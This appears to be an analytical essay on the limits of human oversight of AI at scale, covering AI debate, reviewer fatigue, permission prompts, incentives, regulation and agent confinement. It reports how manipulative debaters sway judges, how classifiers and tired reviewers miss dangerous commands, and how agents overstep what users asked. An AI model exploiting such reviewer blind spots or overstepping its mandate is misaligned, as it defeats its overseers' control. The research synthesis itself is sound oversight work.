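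Debate can be compared with a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer, which is the right one half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result. The same could happen in evaluation hierarchies where the people at the top read one persuasive report and hear no objections to it.

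*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges' answers before and after a debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, so they were still wrong about four times in ten. A smaller rise on related topics could easily be due to chance. Results for AI judges were mixed: GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that drop may also be due to chance.

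A more skillful debater can also mislead people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about detective stories in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side use jargon, fallacies, extra length or repeated reminders of an early claim. This shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, plus or minus about six points. The study was too small to show which of the four techniques worked.

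Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Since each order accounted for about half of the participants, they were right only slightly more than half the time overall. The difference may come from the stories rather than the speaking order. There were only four stories, and the honest side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the two in which it spoke first may have been easier.

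The experiment was a hard test for debate. The innocent suspect was the one readers of the story had most often believed guilty, and the researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge. They also scripted much of what the debaters argued, so the honest side could not learn to expose the manipulations. No group judged the stories without a debate, so the results can't show whether debate helped. They do show that rhetoric still sways people when an opponent can reply. People who explained their verdicts by physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time and the others 46 percent, which suggests that better instructions might help.

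Judges can also decide the debated question correctly and still be misled about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that a debater can win honestly while choosing its arguments to convey something beyond that question.

### Do opponents save people's time?

The sessions in the detective study were supposed to take 15 minutes, including a practice round and questionnaires. Judging one debate therefore takes a reviewer about as long as one careful judgment in the running example, and ten people could still judge only about 500 debates a day. Debate may let them judge work that they couldn't evaluate alone, but they would never see most of the million outputs.

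Irving and colleagues proposed a different way to save human attention. People would judge some debates during training, and a reward model would learn to predict their verdicts and judge the rest. After training, the system can answer without a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also replaces the human judges during training with weak AI judges, which assign the rewards. If training makes Alice honest because she expects Bob to expose any lie, a few human judgments can influence an unlimited number of outputs, much like the unannounced checks in Calvo and Wellisz's model. But people would see few or none of the outputs that the developer uses.

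A developer could also keep running the opponent after training. Escalation relies on the evaluator to identify where it might be wrong, while the opponent is rewarded for finding what the evaluator missed. That reward doesn't help if the opponent is a copy of the evaluator and can't detect the error either. Even if the opponent can detect the error, the developer still has to deal with false alarms.

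Suppose an opponent goes through the 999,505 outputs that the evaluators passed. It finds four of the five harmful ones and wrongly objects to 0.04 percent of the rest. This adds about 404 cases to a queue that already has 495. People would review about 100 of the new cases to find one harmful output, compared with about five in the original queue. With only 500 reviews a day, they would therefore rarely reach the opponent's objections.

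The opponent would be useful here only if it made far fewer wrong objections than the evaluators make false alarms. The rules of debate encourage this, because a debater that raises a bad objection should lose. Liu and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this would work, because they told each debater which side to take. The developer could also have another AI system settle most of the disputes, but people would then see only those it is unsure about, and its confident mistakes would again go unnoticed.

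## What happens to human judgment as the number of reviews rises?

The figure of 500 human judgments a day assumes that ten people can each make 50 careful judgments and that all 500 are right. But a reviewer who spends one minute on each case instead of ten can review 480 a day, so the number depends on how careful people are. A long queue gives reviewers a reason to be less careful, and even careful reviewers can be wrong.

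### Approving commands in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, the company began making "auto mode" the default for most subscribers. In this mode, an AI classifier checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

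Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment comparing the classifier with people. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no damage.

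The testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic also states how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked the command | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed the command | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

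People in an evaluation hierarchy are supposed to catch what the AI evaluators miss, but the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If both had checked every command and either could stop it, they would have stopped 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone.

Testers also did worse in long sessions. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue could explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, and testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

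Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. According to the earlier post, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

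According to the same post, though, auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it tested people deciding on one command after another in a project that wasn't theirs. It provides little evidence about a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a case.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Users do reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

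Many users turn the prompts off, which is better evidence that the prompts wear people out. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had given the user too little information.

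### Reviewers who check and still miss the fault

More time helps less than one might hope. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to do them with. On two tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the built-in tests didn't reveal. They warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

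The participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults, or 39 percent. The researchers traced how far they got each time:

| Step | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Understood the evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the fault | 26 |

They fixed the other two faults without going through all of these steps. Most of the failures came at the second step, where people made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the fault, and neither did a test with a canceled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero.

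Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to the repair, so the difference doesn't show that everyone would find more faults by looking longer. Still, these times are in the range of the ten-minute judgments in the running example, and participants left 61 percent of the faults in place.

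In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained, they also rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is a particular problem for the people at the top, because nobody else checks their judgments. If they feel as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, they can't tell which judgments need a second look.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues tested whether people can improve on an AI system that is usually right. They gave 192 people four difficult two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot for as long as they liked, and took about seven minutes per question. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right, and the researchers chose the questions so that its first answer was right on exactly three of the four.

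People were right 55 percent of the time before they talked to the chatbot and 71 percent afterwards. The chatbot's first answers were right 75 percent of the time, so participants would have scored higher by accepting them all. They gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong, but their overall score implies that they gave a wrong answer on about 100 of the 576 that it had got right. In a second study, people who researched the AI's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

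The chatbot in these conversations was a 2023 model, and the participants had no expertise in the subjects. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but they would probably be more convincing. Experts might do much better. In the coding study, the seven people who rated themselves as advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the faults and the six beginners fixed 17 percent, but these groups are too small for a reliable comparison.

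### Tiredness, habit and rare faults

People are bad at noticing things that rarely happen. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Later, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for targets, much as baggage screeners do, and found that they missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare, which tiredness alone can't explain.

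Dissanayake and colleagues cite decades of automation research in which people monitored a system less closely once it had proved reliable. Their own data may show the same effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference may not appear in a larger study.

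Reviewers who miss faults because they are tired need breaks or shorter queues, while those who miss them because faults are rare and they have stopped expecting them need to see faults more often. The coding study is evidence that tiredness isn't the only cause. Participants fixed 28 percent of the hidden faults in the first three tasks and 51 percent in the last three. In between, the researchers showed them their results, and some said they became suspicious when they saw that they had failed. However, the study had only six tasks, far fewer than 50 prompts.

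The AI developer's reviewers do two kinds of work, and harmful outputs are much more common in one than in the other. In the queue of 495 flagged outputs, about one in five is harmful, so reviewers have good reason to stay alert. They also check a random sample of the outputs that the evaluators passed, and only these reviews could reveal a harm that the evaluators don't recognize. About one in 200,000 of those outputs is harmful, so a reviewer may work for years without finding anything and will be tempted to stop looking.

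### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

In Turan's simulation, a reviewer who checks what an AI guard escalates gets less reliable as the cases add up. The chance that the reviewer recognizes a dangerous action is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of cases so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 50 cases. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per case, to 80 percent at the 60th case and 20 percent at the 90th, where it stays.

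When the guard escalates few actions, it lets many dangerous ones through itself. When it escalates nearly all of them, the reviewer is tired by the time many of the dangerous ones arrive. Safety therefore rises with the escalation rate at first and then falls. Turan calculated the best rate for three capacities, using 125 test actions:

| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
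|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The reviewers and their fatigue are assumptions, and Turan points out that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. The Claude Code testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

The result also depends on the guard's ability to tell safe actions from dangerous ones. In this model, adding a case to the end of the queue doesn't affect earlier verdicts, and the reviewer still has at least a 20 percent chance of recognizing the added case if it is dangerous. So if the guard escalated actions at random, escalating more would always catch more dangerous ones. Escalating less helps only because the guard mostly leaves out safe actions, so the dangerous ones reach the reviewer sooner.

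Deciding which actions are dangerous isn't straightforward either. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. It labeled 45 of them safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role.

The same formula shows what overload could do to the developer's review capacity. Suppose each of the ten people follows the curve with a capacity of 50, and the developer doubles their load to 100 cases a day. Each person's second 50 cases add the equivalent of only about 26 fully reliable judgments. The daily total for all ten rises from 500 to about 756 instead of 1,000, and nobody can tell from the verdicts which ones to distrust.

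### Why attention gets more expensive as AI improves

Paying people to stay alert gets more expensive as AI errors become rarer, according to research by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that the school summarizes in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A company may respond by using less AI, by accepting occasional failures without human review, or by choosing a less reliable AI system that keeps people engaged.

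The problem arises because the employer can see whether the finished work is right but not whether the reviewer read it. Suppose a reviewer can either approve the AI's work unread or check it. Checking takes effort worth $1 to the reviewer and catches 80 percent of errors. The employer pays a reward for every correct output. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, checking raises the chance of a reward by eight percentage points, so the reward must be at least $1 / 0.08 = $12.50 to make checking worthwhile.

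| AI error rate | How much checking raises the chance of a reward | Reward needed per correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 points | $12.50 |
| 1% | 0.8 points | $125 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 points | $1,250 |

The employer has to pay this for nearly every output, because nearly every output is correct. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complicated schemes may cost less, but if the payment depends only on accuracy, it still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

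Random spot checks don't solve this. In Calvo and Wellisz's model, unannounced checks could keep a whole hierarchy working because each check revealed how much of the week an employee had worked. In AI evaluation, a check reveals only whether the output was right, and a reviewer who approves everything unread will almost always pass.

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors in a small share of the AI's outputs and pay a bonus to reviewers who correct them. If the employer in the example above plants errors in 5 percent of tasks, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 percentage points, so a bonus of $25 is enough. The employer pays about $1 per task on average, however rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own. For the developer with 500 reviews a day, this would mean 25 planted errors a day.

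Planted errors would also make faults less rare and show reviewers what they had missed. But if reviewers can tell planted errors from real ones, the planted errors stop working, and reviewers may watch only for them. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing errors that the AI made in the past, which look natural but may be scarce.

Financial incentives help only if reviewers aren't trying hard enough. Most participants in the coding study did check, and believed they had checked well. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, telling participants they might earn a £6 bonus made no significant difference. But the bonus depended on whether the chatbot became more accurate when it imitated the participants' way of questioning it, so the experiment was a poor test of paying people to be right.

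### Remedies that researchers have tested

Permission prompts often leave out what a reviewer would need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to send report.csv to an auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, but the user had allowed only summary totals, and several steps earlier the agent had copied raw invoice data into the file. The request looks harmless to a reviewer who sees only the last step.

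The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
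| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. The last design's advantage over the plain log is less certain, because a difference of that size could be due to chance. That design did take less time, at least with these scenarios.

The better prompts also take longer to review. At the median speeds, a person could decide on about 220 requests an hour with the short prompt, but only 108 with the fuller prompt that worked best. If half the requests are unsafe and there are always more waiting, that person would stop about 50 unsafe requests an hour with the short prompt and 41 with the fuller one. The short prompt would therefore be safer if the agents go ahead with whatever nobody has time to review. The fuller prompt is the better choice when people have time for the whole queue, and perhaps also in long sessions, where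 they might start to approve short prompts out of habit.

Showing people both sides is another remedy with limited benefit. In *Confirmation bias*, half of the participants read an argument for each answer before questioning the chatbot. They did better than the others on the questions the chatbot got wrong, but not significantly better overall.

A third approach is to interrupt people less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products in which the user approves a plan once instead of every step. Another option is to let users set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including seven that went beyond what the user had asked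 for. One group approved every action, another left the decisions to an AI reviewer, and the third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group that used them blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that reviewed every action and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the unwanted actions still came to them for approval. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules. Getting fewer prompts evidently didn't make people more careful with the ones that remained.

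These figures imply that people who approved every action stopped roughly 60 percent of the unwanted ones, slightly more than the AI reviewer did. In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped 13.6 percent and the classifier stopped far more. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were unwanted, whereas the Claude Code testers saw one planted command in an entire session. Research on rare targets would predict this gap, although the tasks, participants and AI reviewers also differed.

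## Should people review cases, write the rules or limit the volume?

The AI developer can collect at most 500 human judgments a day, and people who think about oversight disagree on how to use them. Lawmakers have mostly asked for a person who can step in when a decision matters. Some designers of evaluation tools would have experts write standards and let AI evaluators apply them. Others want either to restrict AI systems to what people can review or have already permitted, or to train and equip more people to check the work.

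### Keeping people on consequential cases

Under *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, these overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop the system. Organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

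These duties don't apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

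Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, but it generally sets no minimum share of outputs that people must review. An exception is that when a system identifies someone from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. At two judgments per match, the developer's reviewers could confirm only 250 matches a day.

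The Act's oversight rules may also not apply to many AI agents. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but whether they are high-risk depends largely on their intended use. Article 14 would probably not apply to a chatbot that answers ordinary customer emails, but it would apply to one that decides who gets a loan. They also find the oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people.

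The best argument for reviewing cases is that a person with the authority to refuse can prevent harm, even in circumstances that the rule writers didn't foresee. The affected person also gets a decision from somebody who can answer for it. On this view, the developer's reviewers should use their 500 judgments on the 495 outputs that the AI evaluators flag. With the error rates assumed earlier, they would stop 95 of the 100 harmful outputs each day.

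Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that such review becomes nominal once there is too much of it. Reviewers can do their job only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time each one takes and C is the reviewers' available time. Naito expects lasting overload under three conditions. People or organizations must be accountable for errors, so they can't blame the AI system. Review capacity must grow slowly. And anyone must be able to submit work, so that nothing ties the volume to what reviewers can check.

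An institution may not notice that its reviewers are overloaded, because the number of faults they record can stay the same while they miss more. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty, and catch 80. If the volume doubles, with 200 faulty outputs, and hurried reviewers catch only 40 percent of them, they still record 80 faults but miss 120 instead of 20.

Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions reduce the hours an examiner gets for each application. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. This supports the claim that less time leads to worse review, though it doesn't show that review becomes worthless.

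Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. A team that produces 100 outputs a day and can review 500 would run out of review capacity after about 2.3 years if its output doubled annually. Doubling the number of reviewers would give it one more year.

The argument fits a patent office better than an AI developer. A patent office can't stop people from filing applications, but a developer decides how many agents to run. Naito likewise excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the institution controls its caseload. At the software company that doubled its output, the extra code followed an instruction from management. So a developer whose reviews become nominal has chosen to run more agents than it can check, perhaps under pressure from competitors.

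### Writing standards for AI evaluators

In an early example of oversight through rule-writing, Anthropic wrote principles for harmless answers that let a language model make comparisons people used to make. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a similar role, "Human-on-the-Bridge", for experts who test AI agents. These experts do most of their work before the test begins. They choose the goals and scoring rules, describe the perspectives from which AI jurors should judge, and can add traps for risks in their field. By contrast, a human in the loop intervenes in individual decisions, and a human on the loop watches and intervenes when necessary.

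AI systems do the rest. One pressures the agent over a long conversation, for instance by inventing a company policy or claiming authority. Several AI jurors then score the record and vote again if they disagree. The final report links each finding to the part of the conversation that supports it.

Writing a rule takes the same time whether evaluators apply it to a thousand outputs or a million. Experts can also reuse it for every new version of an agent, whereas manually reviewing each version is impractical. Bousetouane still wants people to validate sensitive cases.

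But someone has to find out whether the evaluators apply the rules as intended. The chatbot company might tell its graders to fail any answer that promises a refund the customer isn't due. Some graders would pass "you should get your money back soon", and others would fail it. The rule's author may not think about such wording until she sees the answer.

Bousetouane, who is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, acknowledges that tests run by a small language model need calibration in subtle cases, by which he means comparing them with the same tests run by a large model. This comparison can show that the small model is a good substitute for the large one, but not that either applies the rules as an expert would. Tests before release also can't cover everything real customers will write.

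The AI developer could have two of its ten people write and revise rules while the other eight check 400 verdicts a day. With 20 rules, that would be 20 randomly chosen verdicts per rule. If all 20 were right, as many as 14 percent of the verdicts under that rule could still be wrong. After 25 days without an error, or 500 verdicts per rule, that limit would fall to 0.6 percent.

This checking doesn't have to grow with the number of outputs, so Naito's objection is much weaker here. But like any small random sample, the checking would rarely find a rare harm that no rule mentions.

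### Limiting the volume

Naito's own remedy is to admit only as much work as reviewers can handle. Naito argues that an overloaded institution already rations review through delays and careless reading, and that doing so openly would be fairer. An applicant who gets only a nominal review hasn't had the examination that the institution exists to provide. The preprint server arXiv moved toward this remedy in 2026, when it limited each submitter to two papers a month.

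A limit on the number of submissions gives people a reason to make each one longer, which takes little effort if AI does the writing. Naito therefore proposes a score based on things that software can count, such as pages, claims and references. The formula divides each count by the median for past submissions, then multiplies together the results above one. In the simplest version, a patent application with twice the usual pages, twice the usual claims and few references scores 2 × 2 = 4. Submissions with high scores carry an extra cost.

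Naito's example of such a burden is making applicants wait in an office for several hours, with an identity check at the start and end, rather than charging a fee that rich applicants could easily pay. He doesn't recommend this in practice, since it would be hard on people who are disabled or live far away. An AI developer could start fewer agents instead. It would still need to watch the size of each output, because a limit on the number of code changes would encourage agents to submit fewer, larger ones.

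Reviewers would have a fixed number of hours, and unfinished work would wait. This protects the quality of review, but the queue grows indefinitely if work keeps arriving faster than they can finish it. In Naito's simulations, which use assumed growth rates, load first exceeds capacity after a median of five years without limits on submissions and eight years with them. Even with limits, half of the demand is beyond capacity by the tenth year. But if the time per submission doesn't grow, limiting the number of submissions is enough for all 30 simulated years.

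The main objection to limiting the volume is the amount of useful work it gives up. If the developer used only outputs that a person had reviewed, it would use at most 500 a day and discard or never produce the other 999,500. Reviewers who recognize harm would then let none of the 100 harmful outputs through. But they could already stop 95 by reviewing flagged outputs, so the limit stops only five more, and the developer gives up nearly 200,000 harmless outputs for each of those five. The limit is worthwhile only if one harmful output does at least 200,000 times as much damage as an ordinary one does good.

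Limiting the volume seems absurd for most emails, but it could be reasonable for an agent that can attack computer networks or delete a hospital's records. A developer could limit only the actions that would be hard to undo, and let agents draft text or suggest code freely. This would keep case review manageable where it matters most.

### Confining agents in advance

A person can also restrict agents' actions without reviewing each one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would register every AI agent to a legally responsible person who approves machine-readable rules for it. A software gate would check each action against these rules before the agent carries it out. Three of the gate's four possible verdicts, including "allow" and "deny", take none of the person's time. The fourth, "escalate", sends the person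 one precisely specified action to decide on, and an approval covers only that action.

Blycha and colleagues compare this to an investor who sets the prices for buying and selling shares in advance. The trades happen later and without her, but they still carry out her decision. Blycha and colleagues also point out that the law has long allowed employers to control large workforces by delegating authority within a defined scope.

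They make a bolder claim about span of control. A manager can keep only so many reporting lines in mind, but under their system the responsible person needs only one, to the agent that directs all the others. If she withdraws that agent's authority, every agent below it loses its authority too. One line may well be enough to stop a thousand agents, but it doesn't show her what they are doing, so she may not know that she should stop them.

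Rules written in advance also leave out things that turn out to matter. Blycha and colleagues discuss an agent that runs an online business under a spending limit and a list of approved trading partners. It could obey both and still mislead customers about prices. They suggest having an AI evaluator judge such cases against a standard written in plain language, but then someone has to check the evaluator. They also want to train a model on the responsible person's past decisions. This model could deny actions or ask for further approval but never permit anything the rules forbid, which limits the damage from its mistakes.

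Confinement works best when one organization controls all the agents involved. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that an organization becomes less able to apply controls as its agents deal with other organizations' agents. Blycha and colleagues propose that the other organizations refuse to deal with unregistered agents, which would require widespread adoption. They list empirical validation as an open question, so no evidence yet shows how much harm their system would prevent or how much useful work it would block.

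If each of the developer's million daily outputs is an action, people would use their 500 daily judgments on the actions that the rules don't settle, so the rules would have to settle 99.95 percent. If the rules left 1 percent open, people would face 10,000 requests a day, 20 times what they can handle. The developer could then allow more actions and accept more risk, or deny more and lose the work those actions would have done. Under Blycha and colleagues' proposal, a surge in requests can lead to tighter limits on what the agents may do, which protects the reviewers but reduces output.

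### Expanding human verification

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* starts from the view that human verification will limit how much the economy gains from AI. In its model, the cost of having a person verify a task is

wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long the true result takes to appear, which may be milliseconds for a program error or years for an investment. Experience helps because an expert can foresee results that a beginner would have to wait for.

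Greater expertise can make verification faster but more expensive. Suppose the feedback time is ten hours for a beginner with an experience of 1, who earns $50 an hour. Verification then costs $500. An expert with an experience of 2 takes half the time but earns $150 an hour, so verification costs $750.

In the model, a firm automates a task when an agent is cheaper than a person, and verifies it when verification costs less than the firm is willing to pay. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. Because only automation gets steadily cheaper, verification becomes the scarce input, and people who can verify well or will accept liability for the results earn more.

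There is good evidence that the cost of automation is falling, but less evidence that verification stays expensive. At the software company, each reviewer's capacity hardly changed as AI tools spread, which fits the model but is only one case. Better tools could reduce the time that checking takes, and the paper recommends investing in them.

The formula probably also overstates some costs. A lawyer can check a contract in an hour even if a dispute over it would arise only years later. The paper counts the whole wait as a cost because the reviewer remains liable during that time, but many reviewers have no such liability.

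The paper's summary measure, the "measurability gap", can also be misleading. It is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose both shares are 60 percent, but only 30 percent of tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, but people can't afford to verify half of the tasks that agents can do cheaply. A firm would need to know how much the two groups overlap.

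In the model, firms deploy unverified work because they keep the gains while others bear part of the risk. The software company let more of its code go unreviewed, but quality didn't drop suddenly on crude measures, so this case doesn't confirm the hidden damage predicted in the paper.

### Who will train the next reviewers?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* also argues that AI adoption erodes the supply of future verifiers, an effect it calls the Missing Junior Loop. Beginners become experts partly by doing routine work, which is the work firms automate first. The yearly change in experience is

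δ × education^γ × (routine work + σ × simulated practice)^(1−γ) − d × experience

Here δ is how fast people learn, γ is the weight of theory compared with practice, σ is how realistic the simulations are, and d is the rate at which experience fades. Because education is multiplied by practice, neither helps without the other. If both have equal weight (γ = 0.5) and practice falls by 75 percent, people acquire new experience half as fast. If practice stops and experience fades by 10 percent a year, half of it is gone after about seven years.

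These numbers are invented, and the evidence for this part of the model is indirect. The paper cites research showing lower demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. It also cites an experiment in which people who worked with AI sent 18 percent fewer social and emotional messages than people in all-human teams. Fewer entry-level jobs and less conversation could both reduce learning, but neither study measured whether people became worse at checking AI systems.

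The equation also assumes that reviewing teaches nothing, since it includes routine work and simulated practice but not time spent verifying. If reviewers learn from the mistakes they find, their skills will fade more slowly than the equation predicts. They might learn little if they approve nearly everything and never hear which approvals were wrong.

Experienced people could lose skill as well. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may lose the ability to notice a missing clause. The article also mentions flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55 percent of the time in situations where they could have caught the automation's mistake. These studies show that people rely too much on automation, which can happen without any loss of skill. The article recommends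 that reviewers regularly work without AI, as pilots fly without the autopilot.

The paper describes another effect, the Codifier's Curse, in which experts who check AI work produce the data that will train their replacements. This may be bad for the experts, but a developer with too few reviewers partly intends it, because 500 human verdicts a day can improve the AI evaluators. The reviewers then get the harder cases, and beginners have fewer easy ones to learn from.

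To expand verification, the developer has to accept fewer judgments now. If each reviewer spent one day in ten working without AI, the team would make 450 judgments a day instead of 500. Training newcomers reduces the number more at first. Suppose two of the ten reviewers become full-time trainers and together train four new reviewers a year.

| Year | Judgments a day | Coverage at a million outputs a day | Coverage if output doubles every year |
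|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 600 | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 800 | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.0125% |

If output stays steady, the training makes up for the lost judgments by the end of the second year. If output doubles every year, coverage falls even though the number of judgments more than doubles in three years. To keep coverage at 0.04 percent, the developer would have to double either the number of reviewers or their speed every year.
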